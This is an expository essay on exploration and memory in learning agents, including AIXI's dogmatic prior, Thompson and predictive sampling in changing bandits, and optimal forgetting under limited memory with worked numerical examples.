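Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we average them over the agent's future, giving later ones less weight. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most ε / (1 + ε). It will therefore follow π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that departing from π leads to hell, and it will follow a policy that earns 0.02 even when a better one might earn 1.

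As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their weights. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic. With such a prior, AIXI can keep playing any slot machine that sometimes pays. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it can keep getting only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them.

One objection is that nobody would choose this prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind it are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation between languages would not exclude the prior, because with ε = 0.01, programs in the original language need only about seven extra bits to run in the new one.

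AIXI predicts well on the path that it follows, and its estimate of how much reward its own policy will get converges to the truth. But it never learns how much reward the alternatives would have got. This problem disappears in some simpler settings. A Bayes-optimal agent becomes asymptotically optimal if every state of the world stays within reach and the agent looks further and further ahead.

### Thompson sampling

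*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI, for example by Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its belief in that hypothesis, acts as though it were certainly true, and later picks again. Ortega and Braun's rule produces this method when the expert always acts optimally.

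Under this method, the player whose machine B lost on its first play would play B again with probability 16%, because that is the probability she assigns to B paying more often than A. If B keeps losing, this probability shrinks but never reaches zero. If B pays 70% of the time, she will try it often enough to find out.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that Thompson sampling works in environments far more general than slot machines. The agent's list of hypotheses can be infinite, but it must include the true environment with a prior probability above zero. The agent must also follow each hypothesis it picks for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about. The expected gap between the best policy's future reward and the agent's then shrinks to zero.

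Leike and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the agent's average shortfall per step compared with the best policy from the start shrinks to zero. The agent's discounting must be regular, with a planning horizon that grows more slowly than time. The environment must also be recoverable. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until time t and then switches to the best one. The gap between the reward it can expect from then on and what an agent that had acted well throughout could expect must shrink to zero as t grows. With an ordinary discount factor such as 0.99, this requirement is severe because recovery has to become faster and faster.

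Without recoverability, the first theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the agent with the dogmatic prior uses Thompson sampling. It will eventually pick a hypothesis without a hell and break the rule. If hell is real, the agent gets zero reward forever, yet from then on it counts as optimal because every action is equally bad. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it hides a treasure. Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp, an agent that explores in phases to gain as much information as possible, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

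A defender of Bayes-optimality can also reply that a Bayes-optimal agent gets the highest expected reward under its own prior and discount factor, which doesn't guarantee eventual success. An agent that explores more has a lower expected reward by that standard, and sometimes it will receive far less.

Leike and colleagues give an example of this kind. Suppose machine 1 always pays $0.96. Exactly one of ten other machines always pays $1, the other nine never pay, and the agent doesn't know which one pays. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, machine 1 has a discounted average payoff of $0.96 per play. Searching for the best machine averages $0.956, because the failed tries come first. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never searches. If it plays 1,000 times, it earns $960, while an agent that searched would earn $995.50 on average. But its discount factor corresponds to an expected lifetime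 of 100 plays, over which searching would earn $95.50 on average and machine 1 would earn $96.

With 1,000 other machines instead of ten, searching is worth only $0.10 per play. Thompson sampling searches anyway, because the best machine is one of the others under every hypothesis it might pick.

The reply is convincing where the trouble comes from discounting, since a discount factor of 0.999 is enough to make the agent search among the ten machines. The reply is much less convincing for the dogmatic prior, because giving more weight to future reward only strengthens the agent's reason to avoid actions it believes could lead to an eternal hell. Data can correct the poor prior of a system that only predicts, as long as the prior doesn't exclude the truth, but an agent that acts may never see the data that would correct its prior. Its designer therefore has to choose the prior more carefully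 or make the agent explore more than its own estimates justify.

### Information that soon goes out of date

Thompson sampling explores too much when what it learns soon becomes outdated. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) show this with two coins in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*. At each step the agent tosses one of the coins and earns $1 for heads. Coin 1 lands heads 99% of the time. Coin 2 comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. At each step there is a 99% chance that somebody replaces Coin 2 with another coin from the bag. The agent knows all this but can't see when this happens.

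One toss of coin 2 reveals what kind of coin it was. But even after heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is only 50.5%, compared with 99% for coin 1. No result could make the agent choose coin 2 next time, so by Good's argument about free evidence, the information is worth nothing. Tossing coin 2 also costs 49 cents on average, so the agent should always toss coin 1.

A Thompson sampler doesn't do this. At every step, it picks a hypothesis about the coin currently in play. About half the time, the hypothesis is that coin 2 always lands heads, so the sampler tosses coin 2. Liu and colleagues calculate that it earns at most 75 cents per step instead of 99. If there are many coins like coin 2, and only 1% of those in the bag land heads, the sampler almost always picks a hypothesis in which at least one of them lands heads, and it earns at most 2 cents per step.

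The agent's belief is exact in both cases, so better tracking wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues make this point about many earlier versions of Thompson sampling for changing environments, which discount old data or restart after a change. These versions improve the estimate of each option's current reward, but none of them accounts for how long that estimate will remain useful.

Their alternative, predictive sampling, changes what the agent imagines. At each step, it:

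- picks at random, according to its belief, a complete sequence of future payoffs for every option;
- works out what each option should pay now if that future were going to happen;
- chooses the option with the highest result.

The agent learns very little about the current coin 2 from an imagined future, because somebody will probably have replaced the coin by the next step. Its estimate for coin 2 stays between 0.49 and 0.51 whatever future it imagines. Its estimate for coin 1 is 0.99, so it always tosses coin 1. If nobody ever replaced coin 2, the agent would learn exactly what kind of coin it was from an imagined future, and would behave just like a Thompson sampler. Liu and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when payoff probabilities don't change.

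The same effect occurs to varying degrees when payoffs drift. Suppose two options have average payoffs that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each payoff also has a standard deviation of 1. One option's average changes slowly, keeping 0.9 of its value from step to step, while the other's changes fast, keeping 0.1. Random changes make up the rest. If the agent hasn't tried either option for a long time, Thompson sampling draws its estimates for both with a standard deviation of 1. By Liu and colleagues' formula, predictive sampling uses 0.75 for the slow option and 0.07 for the fast one. A wider spread gives an option more chances to have the higher estimate, so predictive sampling explores the slow option much more.

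Liu and colleagues also bound the regret, which here is the agent's shortfall compared with someone who knows all future payoffs and uses them to judge the present ones. For K options that pay either 0 or 1, the total regret over T steps is at most

√( ½ · K · T · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) )

where Δₜ is the information that the payoffs at time t provide about all later payoffs, beyond what earlier payoffs had already provided. In a world that doesn't change, these terms have a finite total, because there is only so much to learn. If the world changes almost completely at every step, each term is close to zero, because nothing the agent sees today helps it tomorrow. For the two coins, Δₜ is about 0.00007 bits, and the bound works out at less than 1 cent per step.

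The bound is weaker in between. In a similar game where the known coin lands heads 90% of the time, the chance of replacement must be above 85% for the bound to guarantee that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling. Below 78%, the bound doesn't even guarantee that predictive sampling beats choosing at random.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues tested pairs of options whose average payoffs retained between 10% and 90% of their value at each step. Predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling for every pair. In two further environments, it also earned more than three methods designed for changing payoffs, which used discounting, a sliding window and periodic restarts. The comparison favoured predictive sampling because it had the exact model of how the payoffs changed, while the others received only a summary such as the number of changes.

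Predictive sampling is also a rule of thumb rather than a solution to the Bayes-adaptive problem. Liu and colleagues describe a case where it ignores how long information will last. If an option's payoff has no noise and changes only every τ steps, then on most steps the next payoff in the imagined future equals the present one, so the agent explores exactly as a Thompson sampler would, whether τ is 10 or 10,000. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether future payoffs are the best thing to imagine, and suggest future best actions as an alternative. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) develops that idea with an agent that seeks information about which options will be best later. So far its guarantee is no better than Thompson sampling's, apart from a constant factor.

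### When change calls for more exploration

An agent can also fail by exploring too little in a changing world. Reinforcement learners often explore less as they gain experience. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026), an agent trained this way kept following an obsolete policy after its environment changed, and its performance collapsed. A second agent ran a statistical test for change on its own results, started exploring again when the test signaled a change, and recovered.

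Such a test can detect only changes that affect what the agent observes, so an agent that never tries an option cannot tell when it improves. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) therefore makes the agent try a fixed set of options from time to time, even when they look bad. If the agent tries them more often, it detects changes sooner but loses more reward. *Tracking Drift* (2026) instead continuously adjusts the amount of exploration to the speed of change, because too much exploration wastes effort in stable periods and too little delays recovery after a change.

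This advice seems to conflict with predictive sampling, which explores less when payoffs change quickly. Both can be right, depending on how quickly payoffs change. Suppose machine A still pays 60% of the time, while machine B has one state in which it always pays and another in which it never does. At each step, somebody resets B with probability q, choosing one of the two states at random.

If q is zero, one try establishes permanently whether B pays. If q is above 0.8, trying B is pointless, because even after a win the chance of another is below 60%. If q is 0.1, B is worth playing again after a win, since the next play will win 95% of the time. After a loss, the probability that B pays climbs from 5% at the next step to 33% after ten steps, and continues towards 50%, so the player should eventually try it again. Repeated exploration is worthwhile when the world changes often enough to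 make old results doubtful, but slowly enough for new ones to be useful.

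## What should an agent with limited memory forget?

The player with two slot machines has to remember only how often machine B has won and lost, but even this takes more memory the longer she plays. If she initially thinks every winning probability equally likely, she also thinks every number of wins from 0 to n equally likely in her first n plays. Storing that number takes log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 10 bits after 1,000 plays and 20 after a million. Storing the average payout instead doesn't help, because the average has just as many possible values. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) use a running average of coin tosses to illustrate that an agent with a fixed amount of memory can't keep an exact average of an endless series.

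Most exact beliefs take a lot of memory to store. The Kalman filter's estimate can be any real number, so writing it down exactly could take infinitely many digits. Every real agent therefore rounds, drops or ignores some of what it has observed.

An agent's information capacity is the limit on how many bits about its history it can retain. Kumar and colleagues define it as a limit on the entropy of the memory state, which approximates the storage space a large memory needs. They argue that computing time usually sets the limit in practice, because a neural network with more parameters takes longer to update and a larger archive takes longer to search. They add that large networks typically use only a fraction of their storage to retain information from data, and that the rest makes training easier.

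### What missing information costs

Suppose an agent only has to predict its next observation, and its predictions don't affect what it observes. Let Lₜ be the list of everything it has observed so far. An agent that remembered the whole list and reasoned perfectly would have some average surprise at the next observation. Kumar and colleagues define an agent's prediction error as its extra surprise compared with this ideal, and divide it into two parts:

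- informational error is the extra surprise of an agent that makes the best possible predictions from the memory it has;
- inferential error is whatever surprise the agent adds by making worse predictions than its memory allows.

Their theorem gives the exact size of the informational error:

informational error = I(Oₜ₊₁; Lₜ | Mₜ)

The right-hand side is the information about the next observation that is in the history but not in the memory.

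The proof starts from the average surprise of each agent, which is H(Oₜ₊₁ | Mₜ) for an agent that makes the best use of its memory and H(Oₜ₊₁ | Lₜ) for the ideal agent. The agent computed its memory from the history, so the memory adds no information about the next observation to what the history already provides, and H(Oₜ₊₁ | Lₜ) = H(Oₜ₊₁ | Lₜ, Mₜ). The error is therefore H(Oₜ₊₁ | Mₜ) − H(Oₜ₊₁ | Lₜ, Mₜ), which is the definition of the mutual information above.

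For example, a switch that never moves is equally likely to be on or off, and a sensor reads its position correctly 80% of the time. An agent has taken two readings but can remember only the latest. The next reading will match the one it remembers with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its average surprise is at least 0.904 bits. An agent that remembered both readings would have an average surprise of 0.855 bits. The informational error is the difference, 0.049 bits.

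Now suppose the agent also forgets that its remembered reading may be wrong, and gives the next reading an 80% chance of matching it. Its average surprise rises to 0.962 bits, and the increase of 0.058 bits is inferential error. More memory would not remove this error, and the agent would still have the other part of its error if it reasoned better.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that B bits of memory can reduce an agent's surprise by at most B bits. The reduction is usually much smaller. The agent with the switch uses a full bit to store its reading, but this lowers its surprise at the next reading only from 1 bit to 0.904 bits, because much of the stored bit records the sensor's errors.

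Like royf's inequality, the theorem is about averages under a model. Kumar and colleagues use the designer's probabilities throughout, so a designer with a mistaken model will also be mistaken about which information is missing.

### Old information or new

An agent whose memory is full must forget something old to store something new. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. Stability is the ability to keep useful old information, and plasticity is the ability to take in useful new information.

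The agent with room for one reading has to choose between its first and its second. If the switch never moves, the agent loses 0.049 bits either way. If the switch has a 10% chance of flipping before each new reading, the agent loses 0.018 bits by replacing the old reading and 0.040 bits by ignoring the new one. It should forget the old reading, because the new one is a better guide to where the switch is now.

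Kumar and colleagues divide the informational error in the same way. Let F be all future observations. If the world and the agent have settled into a steady pattern,

informational error = I(F; Mₜ₋₁ | Mₜ, Oₜ) + I(F; Oₜ | Mₜ)

The first term is the error from forgetting. It counts information about the future that was in the old memory but is in neither the new memory nor the latest observation. The second term, which they call implasticity, counts information about the future that the latest observation contained and the agent failed to store. (The formula also assumes that any inputs the agent receives along with its observations are independent of the past.)

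Both terms count only information that would improve later predictions. A poker player who forgets a deck's old order after a thorough shuffle has no forgetting error. Researchers often test how well a learning system still performs old tasks. Kumar and colleagues object that this can reward the system for remembering things it will never need again. They propose judging an agent by its average reward over an unlimited future, given a limit on its computation at each step. By this standard, an agent can do well even if it forgets something it will need, as long as it can relearn it quickly. Their example is a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and relearns it for a year-long project.

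Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an agent that tracks a drifting quantity by moving its estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reading. If the agent stores its estimate exactly, it has no forgetting error, because anyone with the new estimate and the latest reading can work out the old estimate. The error appears once the agent has to round, which they represent as random noise just large enough to keep the memory within its capacity. In their calculations, with a capacity of about 2.9 bits, a higher α generally means more forgetting and less implasticity. Both trends reverse slightly when α is close to 1.

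Kumar and colleagues prove that the best value of α is the same for every memory capacity. This is because the noise multiplies the correlation between the estimate and the true quantity by a factor that depends only on the capacity. With 1 bit, for example, the factor is 0.866 for every α. The α that gives the highest correlation without noise therefore also gives the highest correlation with it. In the earlier Kalman example, this α is 0.627.

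The result depends on holding the capacity fixed. If the rounding errors have a fixed size instead, the best α rises with that size, since a higher α makes old errors fade faster. The calculation also assumes that the designer knows how fast the quantity drifts. An agent can learn a suitable α while running, but it then has to store α and other figures, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count this storage toward the memory limit.

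### Tracking with a few bits

How much accuracy does a given amount of memory buy? Wen and colleagues answer this for systems of the Kalman type. Their agent knows the model exactly, but its memory may retain at most B bits of information about its history:

I(Mₜ; Lₜ) ≤ B

In the earlier Kalman example, where the state keeps 0.95 of its value at each step, the best possible average squared error in the long run is

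0.608 + 9.649 × 4⁻ᴮ

The 0.608 is the variance of the exact belief after a reading, which no amount of memory can reduce. The 9.649 is the variance of the exact belief's central estimate, which is what the agent has to remember. Each extra bit removes three quarters of the error that more memory could avoid:

| Bits about the history | Average squared error | Bits about the present state |
|---|---|---|
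| 0 | 10.26 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.02 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.88 |
| unlimited | 0.61 | 2.04 |

Three bits are therefore almost as good as unlimited memory here. The last column is lower than the first because even an exact estimate partly reflects sensor noise, and the agent stores some of that noise along with information about the state.

The best agent stores an imprecise copy of the exact estimate. With 1 bit, it multiplies the estimate by 0.75 and adds random noise with variance 1.81. The noise represents rounding, and the multiplication moves the result towards zero, the long-run average, which is sensible when a memory is imprecise.

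Wen and colleagues prove that an agent tracking a single quantity doesn't need an exact estimate to copy from. With only its previous blurred copy and the new reading, it does as well as an agent that could reread its entire history at every step but write down only B bits about it. In the example, updating multiplies the old estimate by 0.373, so the old blur shrinks too. The remaining blur is less than the limit requires, so the agent adds fresh noise to make up the difference.

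An agent with 1 bit of memory has 0.73 bits of information about the present state just before a reading. Its memory and the reading together contain 1.85 bits. An exact Bayesian would keep all of this information, but this agent can keep only 0.88 bits. It still knows more after the update than before, but it discards most of what the reading added. In the long run, it gains 0.15 bits from each reading and loses the same amount at the next change, while the exact filter gains and loses 0.67 bits.

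B limits an average amount of information, and Wen and colleagues say that this is looser than a limit on physical memory. The difference matters when memories are small. With one physical bit, an agent could at best record whether the exact estimate was above or below zero, and its average squared error would be at least 4.11 instead of 3.02.

### Dividing memory among several quantities

An agent that tracks many things at once has to decide how much memory to give each of them. For separate quantities, Wen and colleagues choose the numbers of bits B₁, B₂, … to minimise the total avoidable error

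v₁ · 4^(−B₁) + v₂ · 4^(−B₂) + …

where v is the variance of the exact estimate for each quantity. The next fraction of a bit should always go to the quantity with the largest remaining term. Some quantities may get no memory at all.

In one of their cases, an agent tracks 300 quantities. At each step, a hundred of them keep 0.99 of their value, a hundred keep 0.95 and a hundred keep 0.9. For every quantity, the random changes and the sensor noise each have variance 1. By the formula, the first 118 bits of memory should go to the slowest group (0.99). The middle group gets a share of anything beyond that, and the fastest group gets nothing until the agent has 223 bits. From then on, each quantity in the slowest group gets 1.18 bits more than one in the middle group and 1.71 bits more than one in the fastest.

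The slow quantities get more memory mainly because they vary more, not because they are slow. All the quantities receive random changes of the same size, so the slow ones drift much further from zero. Their long-run variance is 50, compared with 5 for the fastest group, so an agent without memory would make much larger errors about them. If all 300 had the same long-run variance of 10.26 and the same sensor noise, a quantity that keeps 0.99 of its value at each step would get only 0.03 bits more than one that keeps 0.9. The difference is small because new readings arrive at every step, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its memory for long. Slowness would matter more if readings were rare or the agent had to predict further ahead.

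Sensor quality also affects how the agent should divide its memory. In another case, all the quantities change in the same way, but the agent observes some much more clearly than others. The formula gives 0.82 more bits to a quantity with the best sensor than to one with the worst, because the agent learns little from the worst sensor and so has little worth storing.

### When acting is limited too

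Wen and colleagues limit what an agent can remember and judge it by its errors about the state. In the earlier *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs* (2012), Roy Fox and Naftali Tishby studied agents that also have to choose actions, which have costs but don't change the world. The agent can keep only an approximation of its belief, and Fox and Tishby look for the one that minimizes the agent's costs. If the same action is best under two beliefs, both now and later, the agent can save memory by treating them as one, however different they are, whereas an agent judged by its squared error would try to keep them separate.

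In later work on Kalman-type systems, Fox and Tishby also limit the information that can pass between an agent's senses, memory and actions. Such a limit can make an agent act badly even on what it knows. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent that knows its position exactly has to name it. If only 0.278 bits can pass from the agent's memory to its action, it can be right at most 80% of the time. If its memory contains only one sensor reading that is right 80% of the time, the maximum falls to 68%.

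Kumar and colleagues' theorem does not count this loss as informational error, because the information is in the memory. A designer would have to count it as inferential error, although better reasoning alone would not remove it. A designer with a limited budget may therefore do better to improve the connection between memory and action than to add memory.

### How much do neural networks forget?

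The agents described so far forget optimally because their designers know exactly how the world changes. Neural networks forget without being designed to. Sanati and colleagues measured how much these networks forget, using the self-consistency test that exact Bayesian learners pass.

Sanati and colleagues run the test on many copies of a network, so the original's training continues undisturbed. Each copy trains on its own predictions for up to 40 steps. Inputs that the network doesn't model come from held-out data. The researchers compare the copies' average predictions with the original's, usually by relative entropy.

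Sanati and colleagues ran their main experiments on small networks with a single hidden layer. In one, they trained the networks to fit a curve to 40 data points and varied the momentum, a setting that carries part of each adjustment of the network over into the next. Networks with higher momentum forgot more, but training was most efficient, measured by how quickly the training error fell, at a momentum of 0.9. When they varied the size of the network instead, the most efficient size also involved some forgetting. They conclude that forgetting is necessary for efficient adaptation in deep learning.

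This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Momentum affects the speed of training in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that forgetting made the networks learn faster. The paper's further results also show no consistent relationship between forgetting and efficiency. Training on larger batches of data reduced forgetting and increased efficiency, while reducing the noise in the data increased both. Testing whether forgetting itself helps would require changing how much a network forgets while keeping everything else about its training the same.

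Another experiment tested a sudden change in the data. A network learned to classify points from two interlocking crescents, seeing one class first and then the other. Its measured forgetting jumped when the second class replaced the first. The comparison included only four runs, but a reasonable measure should show such a jump, since networks are known to overwrite old skills when they start a new task.

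Sanati and colleagues also tested a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learner that uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. It learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart. Each copy of the learner needed its own networks and store of past experience, and continued to act in a simulated environment. Over ten runs, the learner's training error and forgetting were both low at first, rose as it met new situations, and then fell. Sanati and colleagues describe this forgetting as a deliberate mechanism for balancing new knowledge against old. A simpler explanation is that the network changed most when its errors were large, and that larger changes disturbed more of what it had learned.

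Experiments this small can show that the measure responds sensibly to known causes of forgetting, and that the settings that forget least don't always learn fastest. They can't show how much a large network forgets or should forget. The test also doesn't distinguish useful from useless information. In one of Sanati and colleagues' thought experiments, a memory that holds the latest five bits forgets whenever it is full. Kumar and colleagues' forgetting error would be zero for this memory if the older bits had no bearing on the future.

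### Learning without end in an unchanging world

In a world with fixed rules, an agent with unlimited memory can eventually finish learning, but one with limited memory may never finish. Kumar and colleagues credit this point to a 2007 paper by Richard Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver, *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, and illustrate it with a similar example.

Suppose an agent watches a series of bits and tries to predict the next one. Each bit differs from the one before with a fixed probability p, which the agent doesn't know but which is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. An agent with enough memory will eventually work out which it is. If p is 0.8, it will then predict a change every time and be right 80% of the time. If p is 0.4, it will predict no change and be right 60% of the time, so its average accuracy is 70%.

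Suppose the agent has only one bit of memory. It can't collect evidence about p and also remember the latest bit, which it needs for any useful prediction. Kumar and colleagues' agent stores the latest bit and relies on the average of p, which is 0.6. It always predicts a change and is right 60% of the time on average. It never becomes as accurate as the unlimited agent, and it keeps rewriting its memory even though the rule that generates the bits never changes.

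This agent only keeps track of the latest bit, which may not seem like learning. Another of Kumar and colleagues' examples is closer to the usual meaning of the word. A system predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large neural network can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A network too small to hold both does better by relearning each pattern when its season returns. Similarly, many people relearn how to fill in the same tax form every year.

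Relearning helps the small network only because each season lasts a while. If the two patterns alternated every day, the network would have no time to benefit from relearning either one, and it would do better to settle on a compromise between them. An agent with limited memory therefore benefits from endless learning only if its observations stay similar long enough for it to use what it has just learned.

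In 2024, Khurram Javed and Sutton called a general form of this idea the "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is much bigger than any agent in it, so an agent may be unable to store the best fixed solution to its problem and should keep adjusting an approximate one. Even a world with fixed rules can seem to change to such an agent, because the agent keeps meeting parts that it has forgotten or never had room to learn.

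### An agent that is part of its world

Kumar and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, impose the memory limit from outside by choosing a number of bits. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary. They add that a limit on information is hard to measure or enforce except in simple mathematical examples, and that a fixed cap rules out making the agent larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They propose that the limit should instead come from the agent being part of its environment.

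In royf's model, the agent and its world are separate, and the agent's memory can be larger than the world. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside a world that is itself a kind of computer. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, but a suitable arrangement of cells can carry out any computation. An agent in this world would be a pattern in a finite region of the grid. Its memory would consist of cells, its observations would come from cells at the edge of its region, and the rule that updates every other cell would also update the agent.

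Such an agent can be arbitrarily large, but it is always smaller than its world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that its situation is equivalent to that of an agent in a POMDP with infinitely many world states. They use the Game of Life to show that worlds of this kind exist.

They also propose a goal for these agents, called interactivity. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They define the complexity of behaviour as the length of the shortest program that produces it. In practice, they measure interactivity by how much smaller an agent's prediction errors are than they would be if it stopped learning. An agent that pursues this goal has to keep finding new behaviour that it can learn to predict, and its capacity limits how interactive it can be. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining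 interactivity. Simplified networks that could compute only linear functions did better, and improved as they got larger.

Treating the agent as part of its world is a good answer to the complaint that memory limits are arbitrary, since every physical agent is part of its world. But being smaller than its world doesn't by itself require an agent to keep learning. An agent in an infinite world whose only task was to find the tiger behind one of two doors could use the same five memory states forever. In Lewandowski and colleagues' setting, an agent that stops learning does worse because the goal they give it rewards continued learning. Their approach also doesn't tell a designer how to use an agent's memory. To decide which of 300 quantities to track, and how closely, the designer still has to specify the agent's capacity as a number, as Wen and colleagues do.
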